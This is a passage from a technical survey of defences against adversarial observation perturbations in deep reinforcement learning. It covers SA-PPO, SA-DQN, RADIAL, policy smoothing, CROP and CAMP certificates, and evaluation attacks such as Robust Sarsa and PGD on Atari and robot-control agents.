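training loss = ordinary loss + κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of [ change in the policy between s and ŝ ]

The sum covers only the states in the current training data, whereas the theorem takes the maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited. A small penalty at the end of training therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the return. The hyperparameter κ sets how much smoothness matters relative to reward, and the measure of change in the policy depends on the algorithm.

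**SA-PPO.** A PPO agent for robot control draws its action from a bell curve with mean μ(s). The total variation distance between two bell curves is awkward to work with, so Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. By Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2), so a small divergence ensures a small distance. If both curves have the same covariance matrix Σ, the divergence is

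D_KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

For a single motor whose command has standard deviation 0.5, a perturbation that shifts the mean command by 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.2² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.08. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.16. Because the divergence is smaller when the standard deviation is larger, an agent can also lower the penalty by making its actions noisier, without making its mean command less sensitive to perturbations.

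**SA-DDPG.** A DDPG agent outputs one exact action, and the distance between two different exact actions is always 1, however close they are. A penalty on it would give the training no direction. The remedy is to imagine bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ around each action. When two actions lie a small distance d apart, the total variation distance between the noisy versions is roughly 0.4 d/σ. (The paper has 0.8 because it leaves out the half in the definition at this point.) Since the constant can be absorbed into κ, the penalty is simply the distance between the actions:

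max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂

**SA-DQN.** A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the total variation distance is 0 if the perturbation leaves the action alone and 1 if it changes it. Again there is no slope to follow. The penalty therefore works with the Q-values themselves. Let a* be the action that the agent prefers at the true observation:

max { max over ŝ in B(s) of [ maxₐ≠ₐ* Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

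The inner part is the largest amount by which any other action's value can exceed that of a* under perturbation. Training lowers this amount until a* leads by at least c under every perturbation, then stops because a larger margin would not reduce the loss further.

In all three cases, the standard algorithm still learns from true observations. Perturbed observations are used only in the penalty, which pulls the agent's output on them toward its own output at the true observation. This avoids the trial and error that made earlier adversarial training so hard.

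Researchers already used this kind of smoothing in image classification. One reviewer described the penalty as exactly the one in virtual adversarial training, which penalises changes in a classifier's output around each input. Zhang and colleagues added the link to an agent's return.

Another reviewer asked what happens if the right action changes sharply between neighbouring states. Zhang and colleagues agreed that such environments can be constructed, but argued that smoothness is a reasonable assumption in most realistic problems. The assumption fails for the robot on the walkway. Its dock is on square 3, so it has to step right from square 2 and left from square 4. If the attacker may shift the reading by two squares, a perfectly smooth policy must act the same way on both squares, and the robot can no longer head for the dock from both sides.

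The penalty is still in use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses the SA-PPO penalty to train agents that must find routes without colliding. It keeps κ at zero for the first part of training and then raises it steadily. It also adds a second penalty, which takes less compute, on changes under non-adversarial perturbations.

### Finding the worst observation during training

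Each penalty contains a maximum over B(s) that is infeasible to compute exactly for a neural network of realistic size. Zhang and colleagues try two approximations, one that may underestimate the maximum and one that may overestimate it.

The first is a gradient search. Plain PGD from the true observation doesn't work for SA-PPO, because the divergence between the policy at s and the policy at ŝ is zero when ŝ = s. That is its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero and the search never starts. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise ξ to every step:

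ŝₖ₊₁ = Π( ŝₖ + η ∇D(ŝₖ) + √(2η/β) ξ )

Here D is the quantity to maximise, η is the step size, β controls the amount of noise, and Π is the same projection as in PGD. The noise moves the search away from the starting point, after which the search can follow the gradient. For SA-DQN, the gap between Q-values generally has a nonzero gradient at the true observation, so ordinary PGD is enough. Either search can miss the worst perturbation, which makes the penalty too small.

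The second approximation, convex relaxation, computes an upper limit on the penalty. A network alternates between linear layers, which are easy to optimise over, and nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, which are not. The relaxation replaces each nonlinear function with straight lines that enclose it. If the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then the output is never higher than the line

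u (z − l) / (u − l)

which joins the two ends of the curve. With lines in place of curves, one can trace the effect of the observation through the whole network and find the worst case cheaply.

This can give tighter limits than interval bounds, which could not certify the action in the first section's toy network at the observation (0.5, 0.4) with a budget of 0.1. Under the relaxation, Q(B) is at most 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1), and Q(A) is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Subtracting gives

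Q(B) − Q(A) ≤ 0.575 − 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals −0.05. The relaxation therefore proves that A still ranks highest.

| Budget ε | Largest lead of B that is really possible | Limit from the relaxation | Limit from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Other researchers had found training on interval bounds alone unstable, so Zhang and colleagues used interval bounds for the hidden layers and the tighter method for the output. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary passes through the network.

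Both approximations lengthen training, by an amount that depends on the task. Humanoid took 4.6 hours with vanilla PPO, 11.0 with the gradient search and 20.3 with the relaxation. RoadRunner took 15.2 hours with vanilla DQN, 38.6 with the gradient search and 46.5 with the relaxation. Training time for Ant with DDPG rose only from 6.1 hours to about 8.

### Two attacks that work without the training critic

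Testing a defence requires strong attacks, but the standard attack on robot controllers, which used the critic from training, was weak. Against PPO, it shows the agent the observation with the lowest estimated value. The agent then acts cautiously, as if it were in trouble, which may help it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports that an SA-PPO agent for Walker2d scored 4,487 without an attack and 4,875 under this one.

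Zhang and colleagues introduced two attacks that ignore the training critic. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) needs only the policy. At each step it looks for the permitted observation that changes the action distribution the most:

ŝ = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of D_KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

SA-PPO minimises this same quantity in training, so an SA-PPO agent should do well against MAD. The attack is also short-sighted, since changing an action doesn't always make it worse.

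The Robust Sarsa attack (RS) tries to lower the agent's return. The attacker runs the trained agent, records its states, actions and rewards, and fits a new Q-function to them using Sarsa, an older learning rule named after the sequence it uses (state, action, reward, state, action). Sarsa adjusts Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent took next. Because the agent no longer changes, the fitted function estimates the Q-function of the policy under attack.

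There is a complication. A finished agent takes much the same action each time it visits a state, so the records contain little about other actions, and the fitted function may have misleading slopes there. The attack therefore smooths the function with a second term:

loss = Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

At test time the attacker looks for the observation that leads to the most harmful action in the true state:

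ŝ = argmin over ŝ in B(s) of Q( s, π(ŝ) )

The true state s stays fixed as the Q-function's first argument, which avoids the error in Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient. The attack depends on hyperparameters such as λ, so the group fitted Q-functions with 30 settings for each agent and reported the most damaging one. The SA-PPO agent for Hopper earned a reward of 2,652 under MAD and 1,130 under RS.

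### Retesting adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues then used these attacks to revisit adversarial training, attacking PPO agents on half or all of their training steps. The results were very poor. On Hopper, one such agent had a natural reward of 174, compared with 3,168 for the vanilla agent, and the strongest attack reduced its reward to 42. The agent had barely learned to hop, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training under attack makes a competent agent more robust.

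A year later the same group repeated the comparison more carefully, and this time adversarial training did not collapse. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trained 21 agents for each method and robot and reported the agent with median robustness. The table shows the results without an attack and under Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack from 2020.

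| Robot | Vanilla PPO, no attack | Adversarially trained, no attack | SA-PPO, no attack | Vanilla PPO, RS attack | Adversarially trained, RS attack | SA-PPO, RS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,755 | 3,705 | 794 | 1,219 | 1,130 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 4,058 | 4,487 | 1,336 | 1,713 | 3,808 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 3,469 | 4,292 | 268 | 1,289 | 3,412 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,241 | 3,632 | 489 | 1,602 | 3,283 |

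Against this attack, adversarial training helped on all four robots, and on Hopper it did slightly better than SA-PPO. The failure in 2020 was therefore probably due in part to how those agents were trained. But when the group trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, the adversarially trained Hopper agent earned only 291, less than the vanilla agent's 636. Their explanation is that the attacks used in adversarial training came from the critic and were too weak to prepare an agent for stronger ones.

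On the other three robots, SA-PPO kept at least about twice as much reward under the RS attack as adversarial training did. On HalfCheetah, this robustness reduced its natural reward to about half that of the vanilla agent.

### How the smoothness-trained agents fared

Among the robot tasks in the original paper, the largest gain was on Humanoid, where SA-PPO earned 6,074 and vanilla PPO earned 884 under the strongest attack on each agent. The penalty also raised Humanoid's natural reward consistently across training runs. It may have helped learning in general by discouraging the network from reacting to irrelevant detail.

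A robot could earn a high reward and still fall. Zhang and colleagues also counted the episodes in which it stayed upright throughout. Without an attack, Humanoid did so in 2% of episodes with vanilla PPO and 68% with SA-PPO. Under attack, the shares were 0% and 34%. With vanilla DDPG, Ant stayed upright in 56% of episodes without an attack and in none under attack. With SA-DDPG, it stayed upright in every episode in both cases.

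A reviewer wondered whether newer algorithms might already be robust, since they stabilise the learned Q-values in several ways. The group tested soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, and found that it was not robust. They trained 11 agents of each type and reported the median. Under the strongest attack, SAC's reward was 808 on Hopper, 1,725 on Walker2d and −212 on Ant. The smoothness penalty raised these rewards to 1,478, 3,854 and 1,940. Natural rewards changed much less, and the largest drop was on Ant, from 5,236 to 4,728.

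For the Atari games the budget was 1/255, and the attack was a ten-step PGD.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | SA-DQN with PGD, no attack | SA-DQN with PGD, attacked | SA-DQN with relaxation, no attack | SA-DQN with relaxation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 |
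| RoadRunner | 45,534 | 0 | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 |

Under attack, the vanilla agents lost nearly all their reward, while agents trained with the relaxation lost almost none. Without an attack, the relaxation-trained agents' rewards were close to the vanilla agents' except on Freeway, where they scored four points lower. Agents trained with PGD were less robust than the relaxation-trained agents on three of the four games, even though the test used the same kind of attack as their training.

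PGD is designed only to change the action at each step, and the robot results show how misleading such a test can be. Results under the RS attack call for the same caution. Stronger attacks later lowered many of these scores, and a learned attacker reduced SA-PPO's score on Ant from 3,412 to 2,511.

Increasing κ does not fix this. On Hopper, the strongest penalty that *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tried, κ = 1, reduced the natural reward to 1,436, and no value of κ made SA-PPO as robust as agents trained against a learned attacker. The paper distinguishes two kinds of weakness. A network may react too strongly to small changes in its input, which smoothing corrects. A policy may also be fragile because it takes routes on which one wrong step is disastrous. The paper demonstrates this second weakness in a small grid world where the agent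 uses an exact table of actions instead of a neural network. An attacker can still steer the agent into a trap repeatedly by showing it neighbouring squares instead of its own.

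## Defences built on provable bounds, 2020 to 2026

SA-DQN training bounds the network's outputs, but only to estimate a penalty. Other researchers have used output bounds to choose actions, to widen the gap between the values of good and bad actions, and to evaluate trained agents. Since 2021, several groups have instead added random noise to the agent's observations, which lets them prove a lower bound on the return of a whole episode.

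### Choosing the safest action at run time

CARRL (certified adversarially robust reinforcement learning), which Lütjens, Everett and How introduced in 2019, leaves the training of a DQN agent alone and changes how it picks actions. The agent receives an observation s̃ that may be false. With a budget of ε, the true state lies somewhere in the box of radius ε around s̃. As Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) describe it in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, CARRL computes a lower bound Q_low on each action's Q-value over that box and takes the action with the highest one:

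a = argmaxₐ Q_low(s̃, a)

Suppose a car's network assigns a value of 8 to swerving and 6 to braking. Across the box of possible true observations, swerving could be worth as little as 2, while braking is worth at least 5. An ordinary DQN agent would swerve, but CARRL compares these lower bounds and brakes. If the observation was accurate, braking is worth 2 points less than swerving.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee covers the network's estimate of the return, not the return itself. If the network's estimate for braking is wrong, the bound is wrong too. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) also consider CARRL suitable only for observations with few components, because of the kind of bounds it relies on.

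### RADIAL: training the intervals apart

CARRL has to work with whatever bounds a trained network happens to have. RADIAL-RL (robust adversarial loss), the framework of Oikarinen and colleagues, trains the network so that its bounds become useful. The loss is a mixture:

L = κ · L_nom + (1 − κ) · L_adv

RADIAL minimises κL_nom + (1 − κ)L_adv, where L_nom is the algorithm's ordinary loss and L_adv is an adversarial loss computed from interval bounds. Raising κ therefore puts more weight on ordinary performance, whereas in SA-DQN and SA-PPO it puts more weight on robustness, because κ multiplies the robustness penalty. RADIAL-DQN uses κ = 0.8, which gives the adversarial loss a quarter of the weight of the ordinary loss.

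For DQN, let a be the action the agent took and y any other action. The adversarial loss is

L_adv = Σ_y Q_diff(s, y) · Ovl(s, y)

with Q_diff(s, y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))

and Ovl(s, y) = max(0, Q_high(s, y) − Q_low(s, a) + ½ Q_diff(s, y))

Q_diff is how much lower the Q-value of action y is than that of action a. Ovl is how far y's interval extends into a's, plus a safety margin of half of Q_diff. Suppose the agent took action A, and an attack within the budget could move each Q-value by up to 2.5.

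| Action | Q-value | Interval | Gap to A | Overlap plus margin | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 3.5 to 8.5 | | | |
| B | 5.8 | 3.3 to 8.3 | 0.2 | 8.3 − 3.5 + 0.1 = 4.9 | 0.98 |
| C | 2.0 | −0.5 to 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 − 3.5 + 2.0 = 3.0 | 12.0 |

B's interval overlaps A's almost completely, but an attacker who makes the agent choose B gains very little, so training works mostly on C. C's contribution reaches zero once A's lower bound is 2 points above C's upper bound.

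SA-DQN trains the network to keep a fixed margin of 1 between the Q-value of the best action and those of the others. When the true values of two actions differ by less than 1, the network can meet that margin only by exaggerating the difference. Oikarinen and colleagues found that an SA-DQN agent overestimated its Q-values throughout an episode of Freeway.

RADIAL is also very sensitive to its margin. Its natural reward on RoadRunner was 44,495 with a margin of half the gap, 20,385 with a quarter and 4,870 with three quarters. The group chose one half for simplicity and never tuned it.

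The overlap loss needs a separate output for each action, which a robot controller lacks. RADIAL-PPO instead puts worst-case probabilities into PPO's ordinary objective. The loss uses the lowest probability the policy could give an action under any permitted perturbation if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest if it turned out worse.

For example, a motor command might have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with bounds that put the mean between 0 and 0.4 under attack. If the agent tried a command of 0.3 and it worked well, the loss uses a mean of 0, the value in that range farthest from 0.3, which makes the command's probability density about 15% lower than without an attack. If the command worked badly, the loss uses a mean of 0.3, which makes the density 2% higher. In both cases the result is an upper limit on PPO's loss under attack, so lowering it tends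 to lower the true loss too.

### Results up to five grey levels

For the Atari games, Oikarinen and colleagues started with the vanilla DQN agents released by Zhang and colleagues and trained them for another 4.5 million steps, raising the perturbation budget ε from 0 to 1/255. They then tested the agents against a ten-step PGD attack with budgets up to five times larger.

| Game | SA-DQN, no attack | SA-DQN, 1/255 | SA-DQN, 3/255 | SA-DQN, 5/255 | RADIAL-DQN, no attack | RADIAL-DQN, 1/255 | RADIAL-DQN, 3/255 | RADIAL-DQN, 5/255 |
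|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL and SA-DQN perform similarly at the perturbation budget used in training but differ at larger budgets, especially on Pong and RoadRunner. RADIAL also trained faster, taking 17 hours on the group's hardware, including the vanilla stage, compared with 35 for SA-DQN.

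The group also used ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, to test whether robustness carries over to levels the agent has never played. On new levels of Fruitbot, RADIAL-PPO and vanilla PPO both scored about 26 without an attack, but under perturbations of size 5/255 RADIAL-PPO scored 25.8 and vanilla PPO scored 8.5. But on the training levels of Jumper, RADIAL training lowered the reward without an attack from 8.7 to 6.6.

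The evidence for robots is weaker. RADIAL-PPO did better than SA-PPO on Walker2d and Hopper, but the main test was the short-sighted maximal action difference attack. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) later tested both kinds of agent on these two robots against a wider set of attacks, including learned ones. On its normalised scale, RADIAL-PPO's average worst-attack reward was 0.133, compared with 0.132 for vanilla PPO and 0.266 for SA-PPO.

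Oikarinen and colleagues avoid calling RADIAL a certified defence because training on bounds gives no guarantee for states the agent hasn't yet encountered. They also warn that RADIAL doesn't address other kinds of change, such as altered environment conditions.

### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

To get a measure that doesn't depend on any one attack, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC), which uses output bounds to work out what an attacker might achieve. The tester plays an episode as follows:

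1. Compute the lower and upper bounds on every action's Q-value for the chosen budget.
2. List the actions that an attacker might be able to cause. These are the actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.
3. From this list, take the action with the lowest Q-value at the true observation.
4. Collect the reward, move to the next state and start again.

In the example with actions A, B and C, A has the highest lower bound, 3.5. C's upper bound is 4.5, so C is on the list and the tester takes it. If the intervals were half as wide, C's upper bound would be 3.25 and A's lower bound would be 4.75, so C would not be on the list. The tester would then take B, which loses very little reward.

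GWC's computing time grows in proportion to the length of the episode. A full search follows every action on the list at every step, which soon becomes infeasible. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two methods on the first 80 steps of Freeway, counting how often the agent scored a point. The results agreed for three of five budgets. For the other two, they agreed in 37 episodes out of 40, and GWC overestimated the worst-case score in the remaining three.

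GWC can underestimate the worst-case reward if loose bounds put actions on the list that no real perturbation could cause. It can also overestimate it, because the tester always takes the action that looks worst at the moment and can miss a slightly bad action that leads to disaster later. An undefended A3C agent on BankHeist scored 1,103 under PGD at 1/255 but had a GWC of 0.5. PGD may have missed strong attacks, or the bounds on an ordinary network may be too loose to rule out any actions, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

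Zhang and colleagues had reported a different measure, the action certification rate, which is the share of steps at which the bounds prove that no permitted perturbation changes the action. A high rate doesn't guarantee a high return, because a certified action may still be a poor one, and a few uncertified steps may be enough to ruin an episode. At a rate of 99%, for example, an episode of 1,000 steps has ten uncertified steps, and one early mistake can change the rest of the episode.

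Two versions of RADIAL-DQN show both effects. One was trained on the overlap loss and the other on an upper bound on DQN's loss under attack. On Pong, the upper-bound version had more of its actions certified (95.0% versus 89.4%), but its GWC was only 2.45, while the overlap version reached the maximum of 21. On Freeway, all of the upper-bound version's actions were certified, but it scored 21.75 with or without an attack, about 11 points below the overlap version.

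### Raising the budget in stages

Interval bounds become too loose to be useful at large budgets, so RADIAL can train only for small ones. Wu and Vorobeychik got further by raising the budget in stages, a form of curriculum learning. They start from a RADIAL agent that already withstands about 3/255 and set out a series of budgets one grey level apart. At each stage they

- train several copies of the best agent so far,
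- test each copy with and without attacks,
- keep the best one, and
- skip any later budgets that it already withstands.

Some versions keep RADIAL's bounds. Others replace the bounds with actual perturbations, chosen to make the agent prefer actions with low Q-values in the true state. To save time, these versions compute each perturbation in a single gradient step from a random starting point and store it for reuse.

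Choosing the best of several copies matters. When Wu and Vorobeychik trained one copy per stage and never skipped, the Pong agent lost every point at 20/255. With the full method it scored 21.0, and it played almost perfectly at 25/255, about a tenth of the brightness range. On BankHeist, an agent trained first on bounds and then on perturbations scored 962 at 15/255, where RADIAL-DQN scored 0. The first agent's natural reward was 1,215, about 8% below the vanilla agent's. The method takes a lot of computing, because going from 3/255 to 25/255 without skipping requires 22 stages of 4.5 million frames each, or 99 million frames in total, even with one copy per stage.

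Wu and Vorobeychik also tested more thoroughly than Oikarinen's group had. They used four attacks, including a 30-step PGD and a search from 1,000 random starting points, and reported the lowest score across the four. They needed the random starts because some of the trained networks had gradients close to zero almost everywhere, which stalls PGD.

RADIAL-DQN did much worse in these tests. At 5/255, it scored −17.7 on Pong, compared with 21.0 in the original paper. Its score fell from 1,183 to 582 on BankHeist and from 23,820 to 7,195 on RoadRunner.

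The curriculum's results also depend on how strong the test attacks were. On Freeway, one of its agents scored 20.0 at 10/255 but 25.9 at 15/255. An attacker with the larger budget can use any perturbation that the smaller one allows, so the true worst case at 15/255 is at most 20.0, and the attacks used at that budget did not find it.

### Certifying the return of a whole episode

A step-by-step proof gives no useful guarantee on the return if it fails at even one step. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem with policy smoothing, which certifies the return directly. At every step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation before it acts, so the attacker can shift the mean of what the policy receives but cannot set its exact value. If the shift is small compared with σ, the distributions of noisy observations with and without the attack largely overlap,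 and any outcome that was common without the attack must remain fairly common with it.

In numbers, if something happens with probability p without an attack, then under attack its probability is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. B is the attacker's budget for the whole episode. To measure an attack, one squares the change to every input at every step, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The attacker may use the whole budget on one crucial frame or spread it out.

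Researchers already knew this formula from image classification, where the attacker chooses one perturbation in advance. In a game, the attacker can watch how earlier noise affected the agent and adapt, so the sum of noise and perturbations no longer follows a shifted bell curve. Kumar and colleagues proved that the formula still holds. For the worst-case environment and policy, an optimal attack spends the entire budget on one component of the first observation. They also constructed an environment where the loss is exactly as large as the formula allows, so improving the bound requires further assumptions about the environment or the policy.

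To obtain a certificate, the tester plays many episodes with noise. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds of Pong, the tester is 95% confident that the noisy agent wins at least 89% of the time. The guaranteed win rate is then 77% for a total budget of σ/2, 59% for σ, and 22% for 2σ.

For games with more than two outcomes, the tester applies the formula to each score and adds up the results. An agent that scores at least one point with probability 0.99, at least two with 0.9 and three with 0.5 has an expected score of 2.39. Under an attack with half of σ as its budget, these probabilities are at least 0.97, 0.78 and 0.31, which guarantees an expected score of 2.06. (This leaves out the small margin for sampling error.)

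Kumar and colleagues computed each certificate at 95% confidence, using 10,000 episodes. The guarantee applies to the noisy agent's average return, not the return of any single episode. It covers short tasks: one-point Pong (usually about 100 steps), Freeway cut off after 250 steps, and two small control tasks. On Pong and cart-pole balancing, the guaranteed return exceeded the return an undefended agent earned under an actual attack.

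The certificates were too weak to be useful for a full game of Pong, partly because a longer game gives the attacker a larger total budget. If the attacker can change each frame by a fixed amount, the total budget grows with the square root of the number of frames, so a game four times as long requires a certificate for twice the budget.

CROP (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses noise to certify single actions as well as returns. To certify an action, it averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation. The larger the gap between the two highest averages, the larger the perturbation that provably cannot change the agent's choice. To certify returns, CROP either adds noise to whole episodes, much as policy smoothing does, or searches through the actions an attacker could cause, which gives an absolute lower limit on the return.

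Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods in four environments. RADIAL agents had the strongest certificates on Freeway. On Pong, the certified radius rose and fell in a regular cycle, so the agent was easier to mislead at some points in each rally than at others.

### Keeping the natural reward

Noise protects an agent but makes the game harder to see. Sun, Gao and Weng measured how much reward agents lost when noise was added after they had trained without it. They then trained agents, called S-DQN and S-PPO, to cope with noise. The table gives normalised rewards, averaged over three Atari games for DQN and two robots for PPO. The attack columns show the worst result among the strongest attacks tried, with a budget of 0.05 (nearly 13 grey levels) for the games.

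| Agent | Ordinary, no attack | Noise at test time, no attack | Trained for noise, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Noise at test time, attacked | Trained for noise, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN | 1.000 | 0.424 | 0.989 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.377 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.926 | 0.310 | 0.929 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.669 |
| Vanilla PPO | 0.870 | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.132 | 0.138 | 0.226 |
| SA-PPO | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.840 | 0.266 | 0.259 | 0.604 |

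Adding noise only at test time lowered the DQN agents' natural reward by more than half and gave almost no protection. Training the agents for noise recovered nearly all of the lost reward. The comparison is a little unfair to policy smoothing, because Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise. Training for noise also did not always help. Combined with WocaR, a 2022 defence, it lowered PPO's natural reward from 0.895 to 0.745.

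S-DQN puts a denoising network in front of a trained Q-network, whose weights stay fixed. The denoiser learns to recover the original frame from a noisy one and to keep the Q-values of the cleaned frame accurate. PPO agents tolerate noise better, so S-PPO needs no denoiser. It trains the policy directly with noise and takes the median of the policy's actions for several noisy copies of an observation.

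Three guarantees come with these agents, all subject to a margin for sampling error.

- **A single action of S-DQN.** Each noisy copy of the frame votes for one action. If 90% of the votes go to one action and 10% to another, and σ is 0.1, no perturbation with a total size below 0.128 can change the winner. That is about 33 grey levels for the whole frame.
- **A single motor command of S-PPO.** The command may change under attack, but only within limits. For a perturbation of half of σ, it stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the commands that the policy gives under noise alone.
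- **The return of an episode.** If the attacker's budget for the whole episode is half of σ, the median return under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the returns without one.

Votes have an advantage over CROP's averages because CROP's radius depends on the range of Q-values that the network can produce, which the tester has to estimate. In an example from Sun, Gao and Weng, the radius is 0.007 if Q-values range from −10 to 10 and 0.086 if they range from −3.5 to 3.5. They argue that too narrow an estimate would therefore exaggerate the certificate. But CROP also clips the network's outputs to the estimated range, and the certificate is valid for an agent that acts on the clipped values.

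The table's scores under attack are test results that none of these certificates cover, and they too depend on the attack used. Ordinary PGD reduced one S-DQN agent's RoadRunner score from 47,480 to 17,740. When Sun, Gao and Weng added the kind of noise the agent itself uses while computing the perturbations, the score fell to 0. On Freeway, the agent scored 32.0 under ordinary PGD and 6.6 under the adapted attack. Earlier tests that used ordinary PGD may therefore have overstated the robustness of smoothed agents.

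### CAMP: training for a larger certificate

Training with noise teaches an agent to play well in spite of it, but does not directly aim for a larger certificate. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, add a term for that purpose. CAMP (certified-radius-maximizing policy) penalises a DQN agent when the gap between its two highest Q-values on a noisy observation is smaller than a target η:

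penalty = λ · max(0, η − [ Q(s + noise, best) − Q(s + noise, runner-up) ])

where λ sets the weight. A wider gap makes it harder for an attacker to change the action, and fewer changed actions should mean a higher return under attack.

Adding this penalty to the ordinary DQN loss makes the network overestimate its Q-values and destabilises training. Wang and colleagues therefore use two networks. A reference network learns the game in the usual way from noisy observations, and the main network learns to choose the same actions. Only the main network receives the penalty, and only where the reference network also assigns the best action a higher value than the runner-up. Fischer and colleagues train their student network in a similar way.

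The certificate comes from Kumar and colleagues' procedure, with 10,000 rounds per agent and a confidence level the tester chooses. It guarantees the noisy agent's average return under any attack within the total budget. The penalty uses several approximations, which affect how good the certificate is but not whether it is valid.

On cart-pole balancing, CAMP at best doubled the guaranteed return compared with training on noise alone. Its gains on Atari were smaller and came at very small budgets. On one-round Pong, they were clearest for total budgets between about 11 and 64 grey levels, whereas changing every pixel of a single 84 × 84 frame by one grey level takes 84. On Freeway, the clearest gains extended to 102, enough for about one and a half such frames. A PGD test at 1/255 makes changes of that size on every frame of the game, so certificates of this kind do not cover it.

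CAMP also barely widened the smallest gap between an agent's top two Q-values. Over 10,000 rounds of cart-pole balancing, Wang and colleagues recorded a minimum of 0 for agents trained on noise alone and at most 0.0002 for CAMP agents, so in some states a tiny perturbation could still change the action.

CAMP agents trained without noise earned about the same natural reward as ordinary ones, scoring 0.91 against 0.90 on one-round Pong and 195.8 against 199.5 on the version of cart-pole balancing with five frames of observations. These figures exclude the larger loss of reward, which comes from the noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a smoothed agent's certified return is well below what it can earn without noise. CAMP training took about twice as long in most environments, for example 28 GPU hours instead of 13 on Pong.

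### Certificates for cautious objectives

An average can hide rare disasters. An agent that always earns 10 and one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability have the same expected return, but the operator of a power plant would prefer the steady one. In September 2026, Li and colleagues extended certificates to an objective that takes this into account, the exponential utility of the return X:

U = (1/β) log E[ exp(βX) ]  with β < 0

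When β is close to zero, the utility is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalizes variance more. With β = −0.1, the steady agent has a utility of 10 and the other has 5.7.

The method builds on ReCePS, a 2024 framework by Mu and colleagues. It bounds how far any attack could shift the probabilities of whole episodes, rather than following individual attacks. With noise of standard deviation σ and a total attack budget of B, the total variation distance between the distributions of episodes with and without an attack is at most 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1, or 0.38 when B equals σ. The method then finds the lowest utility that any distribution within that distance could have. This is a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns, which standard software can solve.

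The guarantee holds at 99% confidence and covers the noisy agent's utility over episodes of a fixed maximum length. Li and colleagues' derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. They argue that an early error affects everything that follows, but that does not prove that later attacks are harmless. Kumar and colleagues' theorem seems to extend the guarantee to later attacks for the two kinds of budget in the experiments. It covers attackers who adapt at every step when the budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a budget that limits the sum of their sizes is stricter.

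The experiments used a simulated lunar lander, cart-pole balancing and a machine that wears out. Agents trained with some risk aversion generally had higher certificates than agents trained only for average return, especially at large budgets, even when the certificate was for average return. Too much risk aversion made the agents overcautious. On the lunar lander, certificates improved as the training value of β fell from −0.3 to −0.7 but worsened at −0.8. Li and colleagues report only certified values, so the loss in natural reward is unknown.

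In the machine maintenance example, risk aversion can protect an agent against false readings. The owner can pay 2 for maintenance at any time or wait until the machine breaks down and pay 5. The best policy is to do maintenance once wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse agent sets this threshold lower. If an attacker makes a badly worn machine look somewhat less worn, the reading is often still above the lower threshold, so the agent does the maintenance anyway.

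## Learned attackers, 2021 to 2022

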